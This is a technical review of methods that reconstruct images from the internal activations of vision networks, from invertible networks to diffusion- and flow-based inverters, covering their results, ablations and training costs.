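The decoder is a ready-made BigGAN rather than part of an autoencoder trained for this purpose. BigGAN also generated the training pictures, so the code of every picture is known exactly. The code is BigGAN's input of 268 numbers, of which 140 are random and 128 describe the class. The class part can take only 1,000 different values, one per class, which would again cause the problem of infinite scales. A small variational autoencoder therefore spreads each value out before the INN receives it.

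Samples from the ordinary network showed proper objects of the matching class when the input was just a patch of texture, but they no longer showed the object in a photograph once stylisation had removed its texture. Samples from the network trained on stylised pictures still showed the object, and that network could even turn sketches into realistic pictures.

BigGAN generates ImageNet objects whatever code it receives, so an object that appears from a patch of fur is weak evidence by itself. The contrast between the two networks is better evidence because both used the same decoder. Rombach and colleagues show selected examples and don't report how often each network recovers the right object.

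### A second INN for named concepts

Viewers have to judge by eye what varies between the samples. To make this measurable, Rombach and colleagues train a second INN, e, which rearranges the code into groups of numbers with known meanings, such as glasses or hair colour, and a leftover group for everything else.

The training data are pairs of photographs that share a concept, for example two faces with glasses or two without. For the shared concept, the loss expects the numbers in the two photographs to have a correlation of 0.9. All other numbers should be uncorrelated. Apart from the log-determinants and a constant, the loss for a pair a and b is

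½ [ Σ_shared (e_b − 0.9 e_a)² / (1 − 0.9²) + Σ_other e_b² + Σ_all e_a² ].

If the number for glasses is 1 in one face and 0.9 in the other, the first sum is 0. If the second number is −0.9 instead, that sum adds (1.8)² / (2 · 0.19), or about 8.5, to the loss. This penalty pushes all information about glasses into the group that the pairs define.

Rombach and colleagues applied this to a small classifier, SqueezeNet, as it learned to recognise handwritten digits with random foreground and background colours. They trained INNs for 20 stages of its training. The table gives the share of each concept's variance that the activations explain.

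| Concept | After 4,000 training steps | After 36,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|
| Digit | 2.57% | 36.08% |
| Background colour | 38.44% | 2.76% |

Before any training, the activations mostly reflected the background colour, which occupies most of the pixels. As the classifier improved, they carried less information about the colour and more about the digit. SqueezeNet could have kept the colour until its last layer and ignored it there, so the loss of colour information is a finding about how the network solved the task. The absolute percentages are harder to interpret. The samples after 36,000 steps generally keep the right digit, so 36% can't be the share of digits that the activations identify.

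The second INN also runs backwards, so it can be used to edit a face. To change the glasses, for example, Rombach and colleagues replaced the group for glasses with the one from another photograph, converted the result back into a code, and decoded it. They then measured how far each edit moved FaceNet's description of the face. The average distance was 1.061 for gender, 1.000 for glasses, and between 0.803 and 0.874 for hair colour, beard, age and smiling.

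These distances agree with the glasses in the samples, but the difference is modest. Even adding or removing a smile gives 0.833. The edited face passes through a code of 128 numbers, so much of every distance could come from the autoencoder changing the person's appearance. The comparison leaves out the distance for a reconstruction without any edit, which would show how much.

The edits also change more than the attribute they are named after. Changing the gender often changes the length of the hair, and changing the age gives thin white hair. The beard group has no effect on female faces. Rombach and colleagues take this as a sign that the model learned the correct causal structure. But nothing in the training separates cause from correlation, and a simpler explanation is that the model reproduces which attributes occur together in its celebrity training photographs. These linked changes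 help edited faces look natural, but they make diagnosis harder, because the distance of 1.061 for gender may be partly due to hair length.

### What limits the method

The autoencoder's 128-number code limits the detail that samples can show. If AlexNet keeps the pattern of a leopard's spots but the code doesn't, the decoder has to fill in the spots. If they vary between samples, this would look like an invariance of AlexNet. If the decoder always draws the same kind of spots, they would look like information that AlexNet retained. The simplest precaution is to show the autoencoder's own reconstruction, D(E(x)), next to the samples. Details that are already wrong in the reconstruction aren't evidence about AlexNet.

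The training pictures limit the results in the same way. Rombach and colleagues gave FaceNet pictures of animals, which it had never been trained on, and trained the INN on animal faces. The samples roughly preserved each animal's appearance until the last layer. The INN had only learned codes of animals, so it would produce animals regardless, and only a sample's resemblance to the particular animal is evidence about FaceNet.

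**The remainder v may still depend on the activations.** Drawing v from the same Gaussian for every photograph is only correct if v is independent of z. The loss encourages this without guaranteeing it. Up to a constant set by the data, the average loss equals

I(v; z) + KL(p(v) ‖ Gaussian),

where I(v; z) is the information that v and z share, and KL measures how far the overall distribution of v is from the Gaussian. Neither term can be negative, so both are 0 only if the INN reaches the best possible loss. A real INN stops somewhat short of that. In the attack experiment, any information about the Siamese cat left in v would make the attack look weaker than it is.

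*Network-to-Network Translation* provides the best evidence that v captures what the activations leave out, in an experiment that created the invariance deliberately. It distorted photographs of animals by flipping, warping and cropping them, and trained the INN to recover the code of the undistorted photograph. The distortions made the shape unreliable, so v had to supply it. After training, combining v from one photograph with the activations of another gave an animal with the shape of the first and the fur of the second. This evidence is only visual, but a numerical check is to train a small classifier to predict, from v alone, the class that the network under study predicts. If v is independent of the activations, the classifier should do no better than chance.

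**Every layer needs its own INN.** The released code has separate training settings for five layers of AlexNet and nine of a ResNet. Training one INN takes less than a day on a single GPU, so this is inconvenient but feasible. Because the layers share an autoencoder, differences between them can't come from a better decoder, but they can still arise if one INN trained better than another, as the figures of 11.8% and 7.2% suggest.

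### Normalizing flows since 2025

Rombach and colleagues used coupling layers, which are now an old design for normalizing flows. According to *Image Generation Models* (2026), interest in flows declined around 2021 and 2022 as diffusion models and transformers succeeded, then revived in 2025 when a team at Apple introduced TARFlow.

TARFlow keeps the scale and shift but changes what they depend on. In a coupling layer, half of the numbers determine the scale and shift for the other half. In an autoregressive flow, as *STARFlow* (2025) describes it, each number depends on all the numbers before it:

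v_d = (c_d − μ(c_<d)) / σ(c_<d).

Here c_<d stands for the numbers before number d, and a transformer computes the mean μ and the scale σ. The log-determinant is −Σ log σ. Training can process all positions at once because the whole code is known. Sampling is slower than with a coupling layer because it has to go one position at a time, since each position depends on the ones before it. TARFlow stacks several such layers and reverses the order of positions from one to the next. *Normalizing Trajectory Models* (2026) explains that STARFlow puts most of its capacity into one deep block, followed by a few shallow blocks that refine the details.

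A literature search found no flow from 2025 or 2026 that inverts the activations of a separate vision network, although the search wasn't exhaustive. Several come close:

- *Flowing Backwards* (2025) trains a TARFlow so that its internal features match those of a frozen vision encoder. The encoder guides the training of an image generator, and nobody inverts it.
- *Multi-Flow* (2025) maps the features of a frozen network to a Gaussian with coupling blocks, in order to detect defective industrial products. The features are the flow's data here, and no image comes out.
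- *Enhancing Low-resolution Image Representation Through Normalizing Flows* (2026) recovers an image from a smaller version, but the flow made the smaller version itself.
- *A unified physics-informed generative operator framework for general inverse problems* (2025) uses a coupling flow over learned codes to find good starting points for a search, in physics problems instead of vision.

A modern version of the 2020 method could be built from existing parts. STARFlow generates the code of a pretrained autoencoder from a text description, so replacing the text with activations would give nearly the same design with a far more powerful flow. A larger code with a spatial layout would also relax the limit on detail. *Bridging Stochastic Flow Maps and Boltzmann Generators with Normalizing Flows* (2026) shows that conditional flows of this type work for molecules, and two of its design choices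 are relevant to images. It uses STARFlow's safer formula for the scale, because the first version of TARFlow uses an exponential function that overflows for inputs of about 88. It also leaves out the autoencoder, because with one the flow no longer gives the exact probability of the original data. An inverter built on an autoencoder would likewise give probabilities only for the code, so they couldn't measure how much information about the pixels a layer has kept.

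## Adapting a pretrained diffusion or flow model

The invertible network of 2020 could generate only images that fit in a code of 128 numbers. Text-to-image generators such as Stable Diffusion use much larger codes and have already learned from billions of pictures what fur, grass and traffic lights look like. Most recent inverters start from one of these generators and add a way for the activations to guide it. They can produce far more detail and need less additional training. However, the generator can also produce a convincing picture while using little of the information in the activations.

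### An early diffusion inverter for pooled activations

Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021), in *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, used a diffusion model but trained it from scratch. Training adds random noise ε to a photograph and asks the model to estimate that noise, by minimising the average of

‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, h)‖².

Here x_t is the noisy photograph, t is the amount of noise and h stands for the activations. Generation starts from random noise, so the same activations give a different image each time.

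The activations were the 2,048 pooled values of a ResNet50. A linear layer reduced them to 512 numbers, which set the scale and shift of normalisation layers throughout the diffusion model, much as the logits do in the BigGAN inverter. Bordes and colleagues trained a separate diffusion model for each network they studied. Most of these networks were self-supervised, meaning they had learned from images without labels.

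Bordes and colleagues checked each sample by feeding it back into the network and ranking 50,000 validation photographs by how close their activations were to the sample's. The original photograph had an average rank of 1.00 for two self-supervised networks, DINO and Barlow Twins, and 1.16 for a third, SimCLR. For a ResNet50 trained on labels it was 5.65, still a good match out of 50,000. The researchers suggest that training on labels gives all images of a class similar activations, so a small error can make another photograph the nearest.

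Samples from the pooled activations kept the object's size, the colours of the background and whether the picture was grayscale. Many people had assumed that the activations did not retain such details, because self-supervised training rewards a network for giving the same output for cropped or recoloured copies of an image. These details varied much more in samples from the projector, a small extra network that people use during training and then discard. A simple classifier trained on the projector's output was also about 10 percentage points less accurate than one trained on the pooled activations, which fits with the projector having lost information.

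Bordes and colleagues also tested whether poor reconstructions came from the inverter or from the network being inverted, a control that was missing for the BigGAN inverter's sideways animals. Their inverter, trained on ImageNet, did badly on street-scene label maps, which show each type of object as a flat patch of colour. When they trained another inverter on such maps and left the DINO network unchanged, the reconstructions almost matched the originals. DINO's activations therefore contained the information, and the failure came from the first inverter.

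### FeatInv: a feature map steers a frozen generator

FeatInv, the method of Neukirch and colleagues, uses the whole feature map instead of the pooled activations, and it adapts an existing generator, a version of Stable Diffusion called MiniSD that makes images of 256 by 256 pixels. For ResNet50, it works as follows:

1. Run the classifier on a photograph and take the last feature map before pooling, which has 7 by 7 positions with 2,048 values each.
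2. Enlarge the map to 32 by 32 positions by interpolating between neighbours.
3. Reduce the 2,048 values at each position to 320 with a small convolutional network, so that the map has the same shape as MiniSD's internal feature maps.
4. Feed the result into a trainable copy of part of MiniSD, which adds its outputs to those of the frozen original.
5. Train the copy and the small network on the noise-estimation loss, with three passes through the ImageNet training set.
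6. To invert a feature map, start from random noise, remove it in 50 steps and decode the resulting code into an image.

The text prompt is always "a high-quality, detailed, and professional image", so anything specific to the photograph has to come from the feature map.

The trainable copy is a ControlNet, a design that Zhang, Rao and Agrawala (2023) introduced in *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* for steering Stable Diffusion with sketches, depth maps or human poses. Stable Diffusion's denoising network has 25 blocks, and ControlNet copies 13 of them, the encoder half and the middle block. If a frozen block F with weights Θ turns x into F(x; Θ), the combined block computes

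y = F(x; Θ) + Z₂( F(x + Z₁(c); Θ′) ).

Θ′ is the set of weights in the copy, c is the steering input, and Z₁ and Z₂ are small layers whose weights all start at zero. The second term is therefore zero at the start of training, and the generator works exactly as before. If these weights started at random values, the new connections would feed noise into a model that already works well.

A layer whose weights start at zero can still learn. Suppose the layer multiplies its input u by a weight w. The output wu is 0 when w is 0, but it still changes at a rate of u as w changes. If u is 2 and a larger output would lower the loss, training increases w. In the first step, only Z₂ changes. After that, the gradient also reaches the copy and Z₁.

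Zhang, Rao and Agrawala noticed that a ControlNet ignores its input for thousands of training steps and then abruptly starts to follow it, usually within the first 10,000. The images look good the whole time because the frozen generator makes them, so FID is a poor way to monitor early training. Feature distance on a few held-out photographs would show when the change happens.

FeatInv also uses guidance, a common method for strengthening the effect of a text prompt. At each step the model estimates the noise with the prompt (ε₁) and without it (ε₀), then exaggerates the difference:

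ε = ε₀ + β(ε₁ − ε₀).

With ε₀ = 0.2 and ε₁ = 0.3, a β of 1 gives 0.3 and a β of 8 gives 1.0. Neukirch and colleagues used β = 1.75 for full feature maps and β = 8 for pooled activations because those values gave the best FID. Any β above 1 changes the distribution that the model samples from and usually reduces variety. Someone who wants to see what a layer discarded should therefore also look at samples with β = 1, even if they are less attractive.

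### Save the feature map, not the pooled activations

For the pooled version, Neukirch and colleagues copied the pooled values to all 32 by 32 positions and changed nothing else. They inverted 10,000 validation photographs, ten from each class, for ResNet50 and two newer classifiers, ConvNeXt and SwinV2. Cosine similarity here is the median over feature-map positions. A top-1 match means the classifier gave the reconstruction and the original the same top class.

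| Network and input to the inverter | Cosine similarity | Top-1 match | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, full map | 0.40 | 63% | 12.32 |
| ResNet50, pooled | 0.09 | 22% | 26.37 |
| ConvNeXt, full map | 0.61 | 76% | 7.14 |
| ConvNeXt, pooled | 0.18 | 18% | 31.01 |
| SwinV2, full map | 0.57 | 81% | 11.56 |
| SwinV2, pooled | 0.14 | 23% | 36.21 |

The full map is far better on every measure, but pooling explains only part of the gap. The low cosine similarity is partly unavoidable, because it compares activations position by position and pooled activations contain no information about position. Pooling doesn't limit the top-1 match, though. All three classifiers use only the pooled activations, so any image with exactly the right pooled activations would get the same top class as the original. A perfect inverter would therefore score 100% on top-1 match, but the pooled version for ConvNeXt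 scores 18%.

Neukirch and colleagues also prompted MiniSD with each class name, without any activations, and ConvNeXt recognised the named class in 71% of the images. The pooled activations identify ConvNeXt's top class as surely as the name does, but the inverter couldn't use them. With a diffusion model trained entirely for that purpose, Bordes and colleagues got much closer matches from pooled activations, including those of a ResNet50 trained on labels. The inverter probably failed because copying one vector to every position of a frozen generator is a poor way to supply it.

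With the full feature map, ConvNeXt scores 76%, only slightly above the 71%, and ResNet50 scores 63%, below the 68% it reaches on images generated from class names. The match in layout, colour and texture is better evidence than these scores that FeatInv uses the map. The ConvNeXt and SwinV2 reconstructions closely resemble the originals in all three. The ResNet50 reconstructions usually have the right objects in the right places, but often the wrong colours and textures.

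How the feature map enters the generator also matters. For SwinV2, Neukirch and colleagues replaced the interpolation and the small convolutional network with cross-attention, which lets every position draw on the whole feature map and makes no assumption about layout. The top-1 match fell from 81% to 55% and FID rose from 11.56 to 22.72 on the same activations, so the whole difference comes from the inverter.

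It is best to save the full feature map, because the pooled activations can be computed from it later but it can't be recovered from them. At two bytes per value, ResNet50's last feature map takes about 200 kilobytes per photograph, and the pooled activations take about 4. For a training set of 68,410 images, that is about 14 gigabytes for the feature maps and 0.3 for the pooled activations. Pooled activations are worth inverting when they are the object of study, for instance because a search engine compares images by them. In that case, a model like that of Bordes and colleagues is the better starting point.

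### Other classifiers as judges, and edited feature maps

Neukirch and colleagues ran all three classifiers on each set of reconstructions to check for noise tuned to a single network. The table gives the top-1 match.

| Source of the feature maps | Judged by ResNet50 | Judged by ConvNeXt | Judged by SwinV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 63% | 60% | 65% |
| ConvNeXt | 72% | 76% | 80% |
| SwinV2 | 77% | 79% | 81% |

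The choice of network used to classify the reconstructions makes little difference. SwinV2 recognises slightly more of ResNet50's reconstructions than ResNet50 does, so the images contain visible objects rather than patterns tuned to one classifier. The network that supplied the feature maps matters more. Neukirch and colleagues attribute this mainly to the newer networks representing images differently. That is plausible, but the newer networks also had advantages unrelated to architecture. They were trained on more photographs, and SwinV2 received images 384 pixels wide, against 224 for ResNet50.

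Because the inverter accepts any feature map of the right shape, it can also show the effect of editing one. Researchers often describe a concept inside a network as a set of directions in activation space, and then have to guess what it means. Neukirch and colleagues split ConvNeXt's feature map into a sum of parts, φ = φ₁ + φ₂ + …, with one part for each concept and one for the remainder. They reduced one concept's part to 25% of its size, then inverted the original and edited maps from the same starting noise. They did this for five samples of starting noise and took the median difference between the two images at each pixel.

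In photographs of the indigo bunting, a blue songbird, one concept changed the sky and background, another the bird's head and breast, and the third the branches and leaves. The resulting maps are much sharper than those made the usual way, by enlarging a grid of about 7 by 7. But the evidence is only four photographs from one class, and reducing any part of the feature map would change something in the image. Repeating the procedure with random directions would show how specific the three concepts are.

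Edited feature maps can also fall outside the range the inverter was trained on. Strengthening a concept worked less well than weakening it, and Neukirch and colleagues suspect that the enlarged values exceeded those in the training data. They also took weighted averages of the feature maps of two photographs. The reconstruction sometimes combined the bird from one with the landscape from the other, but its activations typically matched the requested ones worst when the photographs had equal weight. There may be no natural image with the averaged activations. The generator will produce a plausible picture whether or not its activations match the requested ones, so it is worth measuring the feature distance after every edit.

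### How a flow chooses between red and green

Newer inverters use flow matching instead of removing noise. Each training path runs in a straight line from a random starting point z₀ to the code z₁ of a photograph:

z_t = (1 − t) z₀ + t z₁, with t going from 0 to 1.

A network learns to predict the velocity z₁ − z₀ at every point along each path by minimizing squared error. Many paths can pass through the same point, so the network learns their average velocity. Sampling in a single step therefore causes the same averaging that produced the olive ball, but taking several small steps avoids it.

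Suppose the code is a single number, +1 for a red ball and −1 for a green one, and z₀ comes from a standard Gaussian. At t = 0 the position gives no information about the colour, so the expected code is 0, and one large step leads to 0, which is olive. Now take a point at 0.4 when t = 0.5. A path through this point leads to red if it started at −0.2 and to green if it started at 1.8. Starting values near −0.2 are about five times as common, so 83% of the paths through the point lead to red. The average velocity there is +0.53, which moves the point further towards red, and the share of paths leading to red grows at later times. A point at −0.4 would move towards green instead. Over many starting points, half the balls end up red and half green.

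The random start is essential. If every path started at 0, the average velocity there would be 0, and the point would never move. A trained network's small errors might push the point one way or the other, but the direction would be the same every time.

### One step from a predicted code

FIA-Flow, which Ren, He and colleagues (2025) describe in *What Your Features Reveal*, has no random start. One network predicts the photograph's code directly from the feature map. A second, built from Stable Diffusion 2.1, corrects the prediction in a single step:

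ẑ = z_s + v(z_s, 0),

where z_s is the predicted code and v the learned velocity. A fixed decoder turns ẑ into an image. Ren and colleagues kept Stable Diffusion frozen and trained small additions to its weights, a method called LoRA, on only 4,096 photographs.

For ResNet50's last block, the correction hardly changed the PSNR (20.36 decibels before, 20.31 after). But LPIPS improved from 0.643 to 0.397, and the share of images that a ResNet50 labeled correctly rose from 4.4% to 36.8%. The method needs little data. With 128 training photographs, the share was still 27.7%, the same as with 1,024. The generator can already produce realistic images, so the training pairs are needed only for learning how activations correspond to codes.

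FIA-Flow's training also compares the finished image with the original, using LPIPS and pixel differences. This explains its sharp images better than the argument in the supplement to *What Your Features Reveal*, which is that one step is enough because the predicted code is already close to the true one, so the remaining correction is small and easy to learn. Even a small correction can blend different possibilities. If the activations fit both a red and a green ball, the correction with the lowest squared error still leads to an olive one. Like the adversarial decoders, FIA-Flow gives only one image per feature map.

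Ren and colleagues also inverted the output of ResNet50's other blocks. The share of correct labels was 71.3% for the first block, 71.0% for the second and 69.8% for the third, then fell to 36.8% for the last. The last block's output still carries information about the object, since ResNet50 classifies the image from that output alone. PSNR also fell, from 26.3 decibels at the third block to 20.3 at the last, which fits better with a real loss of detail.

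Ren and colleagues study inversion as a privacy attack, as does much of the recent literature. In split inference, a phone or camera runs the first layers of a network and sends the activations to a server, which runs the rest. *DIA* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024), *Unlocking Visual Secrets* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) and *DRAG* (Lei, Chen and Chen, 2025) all use diffusion models to show that someone with the activations can recover much of the original picture, which people often assume stays private because the server never receives it. *DRAG* extends this to large encoders such as CLIP and DINOv2. The reconstructions are good enough that activations of private photographs deserve the same protection as the photographs. The privacy setting also affects how these methods are designed, because an attacker needs only one good guess at the original image, while a researcher studying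 a layer wants to see every kind of image that fits the activations. Perera and colleagues add that inversion can also be a service, for example when someone needs to see the picture behind a security camera's alert.

### Predicting where to start and how far to spread

Perera and colleagues combine a predicted starting point with randomness. Their method, *Conditioning Source and Velocity*, trains three networks in turn.

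The first network minimizes squared error when predicting the photograph's code from the activations f, so it learns μ(f), the mean of all the codes that fit f.

The second network predicts how the true codes spread around this mean. It describes the spread by a triangular matrix A, and the starting point of the flow is

z₀ = μ(f) + Aε,

where ε is a list of independent random numbers from a standard Gaussian. The covariance of the starting points is then AAᵀ. If r is the difference between a photograph's true code and the predicted mean, the loss is the average of

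½‖A⁻¹r‖² + Σ log A_kk.

When the code is a single number, this loss is the same as the INN's with s = 1/A, so the best A is the root-mean-square value of r. For the red and green ball, the codes are +1 and −1 and their mean is 0, so the best A is 1.

The off-diagonal entries of A make neighbouring values vary together. Suppose the two halves of the ball have separate colour numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1, and a correlation of 0.9. Then A has the rows (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.44). A draw of ε = (1, 0) gives the halves 1 and 0.9, so both lean towards red. With independent noise, one half would often start out red and the other green, and the flow would have to make them match.

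For a 512 by 512 pixel image, Stable Diffusion's latent code has 64 by 64 positions with four values each, or 16,384 numbers. A full triangular matrix over these numbers would have 134 million entries. Perera and colleagues allow correlations only within a window of 5 by 5 positions, which reduces the count to about 830,000.

The third network is Stable Diffusion 2.1, which they fine-tune to predict the velocity from z₀ to the true code. It receives the activations at every step, through added layers that change each of its internal feature maps u into

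u′ = u + γ ⊙ u + β.

A small network computes the maps γ and β from f, separately for each position. The symbol ⊙ denotes elementwise multiplication. Both maps start at zero, as in ControlNet, so training begins with the unchanged generator. The velocity network also receives the standard deviation of each value's starting noise.

The network needs the activations f as an input, even though the starting point already depends on them, because starting points for different photographs overlap. Without f, the network would have to send a given point in the same direction whichever photograph it came from. The images as a whole could still look like natural photographs, but individual ones might not match their activations. With f as an input, a perfectly trained flow ends at a random draw from the codes that fit those activations.

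### Scores on five networks

Perera and colleagues tested the method on the classifiers ConvNeXt and Swin, the self-supervised model DINOv3, and SigLIP 2 and PE-Spatial, which both learned from images with text. They used 68,410 ImageNet photographs for training. They retrained the competing methods in the same setting, so differences in data and resolution can't explain the results. The table gives the scores for DINOv3. CLIP agreement is the share of reconstructions that CLIP assigns to the same class as the original, and the segmentation score measures how well a separate model finds the same objects in the reconstruction and the original.

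| Score on DINOv3 | Perera and colleagues | FIA-Flow, one step | FIA-Flow, five steps | FeatInv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR (dB) | 20.57 | 21.35 | 20.85 | 15.75 |
| LPIPS | 0.193 | 0.218 | 0.207 | 0.375 |
| Feature distance | 0.041 | 0.051 | 0.052 | 0.063 |
| CLIP agreement | 79.7% | 76.1% | 77.4% | 72.0% |
| Segmentation score | 64.5% | 62.1% | 60.4% | 51.6% |

The new method had an FID of 4.49, against 7.08 for FIA-Flow with one step and 5.40 with five. On the other four networks, it scored between 3.86 and 4.98, about half of FeatInv's 7.08 to 9.78. Its PSNR was lower than FIA-Flow's, as is usual for more realistic images. On Swin, however, FIA-Flow's images reproduced the activations better, with a feature distance of 0.567 against the new method's 0.591, and on SigLIP 2 the two methods were equal.

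Retraining the baselines makes the comparison fairer, but the retrained versions differ somewhat from the original methods. FIA-Flow gave better results on all five networks when Perera and colleagues fine-tuned its generator fully instead of using LoRA. FeatInv may perform worse than it originally did, since Neukirch and colleagues trained it on nearly twenty times as many photographs. The lead over FIA-Flow is therefore more convincing than the size of the lead over FeatInv.

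### What each part adds

Perera and colleagues also removed or replaced one part at a time for ConvNeXt.

| Version | PSNR (dB) | LPIPS | FID | Feature distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 20.78 | 0.171 | 4.19 | 0.052 |
| Start from plain noise | 19.80 | 0.197 | 5.14 | 0.060 |
| Start from the mean alone | 21.24 | 0.262 | 11.74 | 0.085 |
| Start from the mean plus equal noise everywhere | 20.87 | 0.175 | 4.46 | 0.055 |
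| Start from the mean plus predicted noise without correlations | 20.81 | 0.176 | 4.50 | 0.055 |
| No activations during the steps | 20.42 | 0.212 | 5.89 | 0.070 |
| ControlNet instead of the added layers | 20.73 | 0.179 | 4.55 | 0.056 |

Starting from the mean alone does by far the most damage, giving an FID of 11.74. This fits the ball example, in which nothing determines the colour if the flow has no random start. Withholding the activations during the steps does the second most damage and worsens every score, so a good starting point can't replace them.

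The predicted covariance is the most complicated part of the method and adds the least. Using equal noise everywhere, with its strength set by the average error of the mean, gives an FID of 4.46. Predicting a separate noise level for each value does not improve this score, but adding correlations lowers it to 4.19. A first attempt at an inverter could leave out the covariance network with little loss in quality.

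The covariance network also gives a standard deviation for every value of the code, which forms a map of where a layer's activations leave the image uncertain. The map requires no sampling, but it includes the errors of the network that predicts the mean, so a high value can also mean that this network trained poorly.

The ablation doesn't fully explain why FeatInv does so much worse. FeatInv starts from plain noise and uses a ControlNet, but each of these choices alone does little harm in the table, with LPIPS at 0.197 and 0.179, compared with 0.346 for the retrained FeatInv on ConvNeXt. Either the two choices do much more harm together, or something else is responsible, such as the frozen generator or the use of guidance.

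Perera and colleagues ran the velocity network 20 times per image for their main results, but ten runs gave almost the same LPIPS. With a single run, their method returns roughly the mean and has an LPIPS of 0.421, far worse than FIA-Flow's 0.201. They closed this gap with reflow, which trains another velocity network on pairs of a starting point and the finished code that the original flow made from it. Each starting point is now paired with only one code, so there is much less to average, and a single run gave an LPIPS of 0.184. The starting points are still random, so the same activations can still produce different images.

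## Estimating the compute cost and working within a small budget

Perera and colleagues started from Stable Diffusion, so their training time leaves out the cost of training Stable Diffusion itself. Most recent inverters have the same advantage, because someone else has already paid for the most expensive part. Whether a suitable generator exists therefore makes a large difference to the cost of a project. A full budget has to cover:

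- the generator or autoencoder, which costs nothing if a suitable one is available for download
- an inverter for each layer of each network
- training runs that fail, or that only serve to find good settings
- sampling images from the finished inverters
- a GPU with enough memory
- disk space for the activations.

In GPU-hours, the first four items add up to

C = G + n(1 + r)T + nms / 3,600.

G is the time to train the generator, n is the number of inverters, and T is the time to train one inverter. r is the number of runs discarded for each inverter kept. The last term is the time to sample m images from each inverter at s seconds per image. Papers usually report T, and the other quantities are easy to overlook.

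### An INN and a BigGAN in 2020

*Network-to-Network Translation with Conditional Invertible Neural Networks* compares one training run of its invertible neural network (INN) with one training run of BigGAN. The INN turns activations and random numbers into an autoencoder's code.

| | INN | BigGAN |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | at most 1 day | 15 days |
| Hardware | one Titan X | eight V100s |
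| GPU-hours | at most 24 | 2,880 |
| Energy | 14.4 kWh | 1,260 kWh |
| Electricity | 3.11 euros | 272 euros |

The energy figures are the rated power of the whole computer multiplied by the training time. The INN trained for 24 hours on a computer rated at 0.6 kilowatts, and BigGAN for 360 hours on one rated at 3.5 kilowatts. These are estimates, and the true figures could be lower.

The euro figures cover only electricity, at the average European price of 0.216 euros per kilowatt-hour. They leave out the cost of the GPUs. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) lists a median V100 rental price of 0.99 dollars an hour in November 2026. At that price, BigGAN's 2,880 GPU-hours cost about 2,850 dollars, roughly ten times the electricity bill.

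The INN column also leaves out the compute needed to train the autoencoder. The autoencoder's decoder has the BigGAN architecture, and it was trained on 211,306 pictures of animals at 128 by 128 pixels. The paper doesn't give its training time. Many experiments with different networks reused the same weights, but the experiments on faces needed another autoencoder. The INN column is therefore a fair estimate for someone who can download a suitable autoencoder, but it may omit the largest part of the compute for someone who has to train one for a new kind of image.

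Sharing one autoencoder between several INNs reduces the average compute per INN. If training the autoencoder takes ten days on one GPU (240 GPU-hours) and each INN takes another 24 GPU-hours, a single INN takes 264 GPU-hours in total, while eight take 432, or 54 each.

The INN also needs little memory, between 4 and 12 gigabytes for batches of 10 to 25 images. Training doesn't send gradients through the autoencoder or the network under study, so both can process the photographs in advance. The GPU then only has to hold the INN.

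Teterwak and colleagues used a much larger training run for their BigGAN-based inverter, which takes logits as input. They trained it on Google's TPUv3 accelerators for 250,000 steps with batches of 2,048 images. That is 512 million images, or about 400 passes through ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs, at only 64 by 64 pixels. They don't give the number of accelerators or the training time, so their figures can't be converted into GPU-hours. The BigGAN column above is the nearest available guide.

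### Training times of recent inverters

For FeatInv, Neukirch and colleagues trained an addition to a frozen diffusion model on two L40 GPUs. Training each inverter took 45 to 60 hours, or 90 to 120 GPU-hours, depending on the network under study. Each training run made three passes through ImageNet, or 3.84 million images in total, so each GPU processed about 9 to 12 images per second.

Perera and colleagues give training times for ConvNeXt in A100-hours, so readers can compare training time and quality on the same hardware. The table shows LPIPS when the sampler runs the network once or five times per image, and FID when it runs the network five times. Lower is better for both.

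| Method | A100-hours | LPIPS, one run | LPIPS, five runs | FID, five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perera and colleagues | 56 | 0.421 | 0.216 | 7.04 |
| FIA-Flow, retrained | 103 | 0.201 | 0.186 | 4.90 |
| Perera and colleagues, with reflow | 111 | 0.184 | 0.179 | 4.61 |

The method that takes the least compute to train needs more compute for each image. With twenty runs, it reaches an LPIPS of 0.171, better than any result in the table. Perera and colleagues attribute its short training time to leaving out the decoding and perceptual loss that FIA-Flow uses in training.

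The 103 hours are for the retrained version of FIA-Flow. The original used LoRA and far fewer photographs, so it probably took much less compute to train.

Reflow, which trains a second network to make an image in one or a few runs, adds 55 A100-hours, or 198,000 seconds. If a run of the network takes a tenth of a second, making an image in one run instead of twenty saves 1.9 seconds, so reflow reduces total compute only after about 104,000 images. Ten runs are almost as good as twenty, and compared with ten runs, reflow reduces total compute only after 220,000 images. A company that inverts activations all day could make that many images, but a researcher studying a few layers probably won't.

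### Sampling and failed runs

FeatInv took roughly 12 hours on one L40 GPU to produce 10,000 images, or 4.3 seconds each. Showing how one concept affects a photograph takes ten images, or 43 seconds at this speed. Measuring invariance takes more compute. Repeating the FaceNet experiment of Rombach and colleagues, with its 25,000 samples, would take 30 hours per layer.

Sampling without guidance (β = 1) nearly halves the sampling time, because the noise estimate made without the prompt cancels out and the sampler can skip it. This setting is also better for studying invariance.

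Failed runs can use more compute than everything else. Neukirch and colleagues write that they trained about five times more models before they arrived at their final design. If those runs were as long as the final ones, the total is 540 to 720 GPU-hours per published inverter, instead of 90 to 120. This estimate is probably too high, since people tend to stop bad runs early.

Papers often appear to understate the compute they used. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared the number of GPUs stated in 140 papers with the number their first authors reported in a survey. The survey number was higher in 46% of cases and lower in 15%. Some respondents said they had run experiments that they left out of the paper. The comparison counts GPUs rather than hours, so it doesn't show how much compute went unreported.

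Copying a published recipe avoids most of this exploration, and short pilot runs reduce the rest. A ControlNet such as FeatInv's usually starts to follow its input within 10,000 steps. With FeatInv's batches of 8, that is 80,000 images, or two to three GPU-hours on an L40. If the feature distance on a few held-out photographs hasn't fallen by then, it makes sense to look for a mistake before running the remaining 90 hours or more.

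### Memory and disk space

Fine-tuning all of Stable Diffusion 2.1 takes much more memory than training an INN. The model's denoising network has about 870 million weights. The usual training algorithm stores each weight, its gradient and two running averages, at four bytes each. That is 16 bytes per weight, or about 14 gigabytes in total. Processing images adds more, depending on resolution and batch size. LoRA and ControlNet need gradients and averages only for the weights they add.

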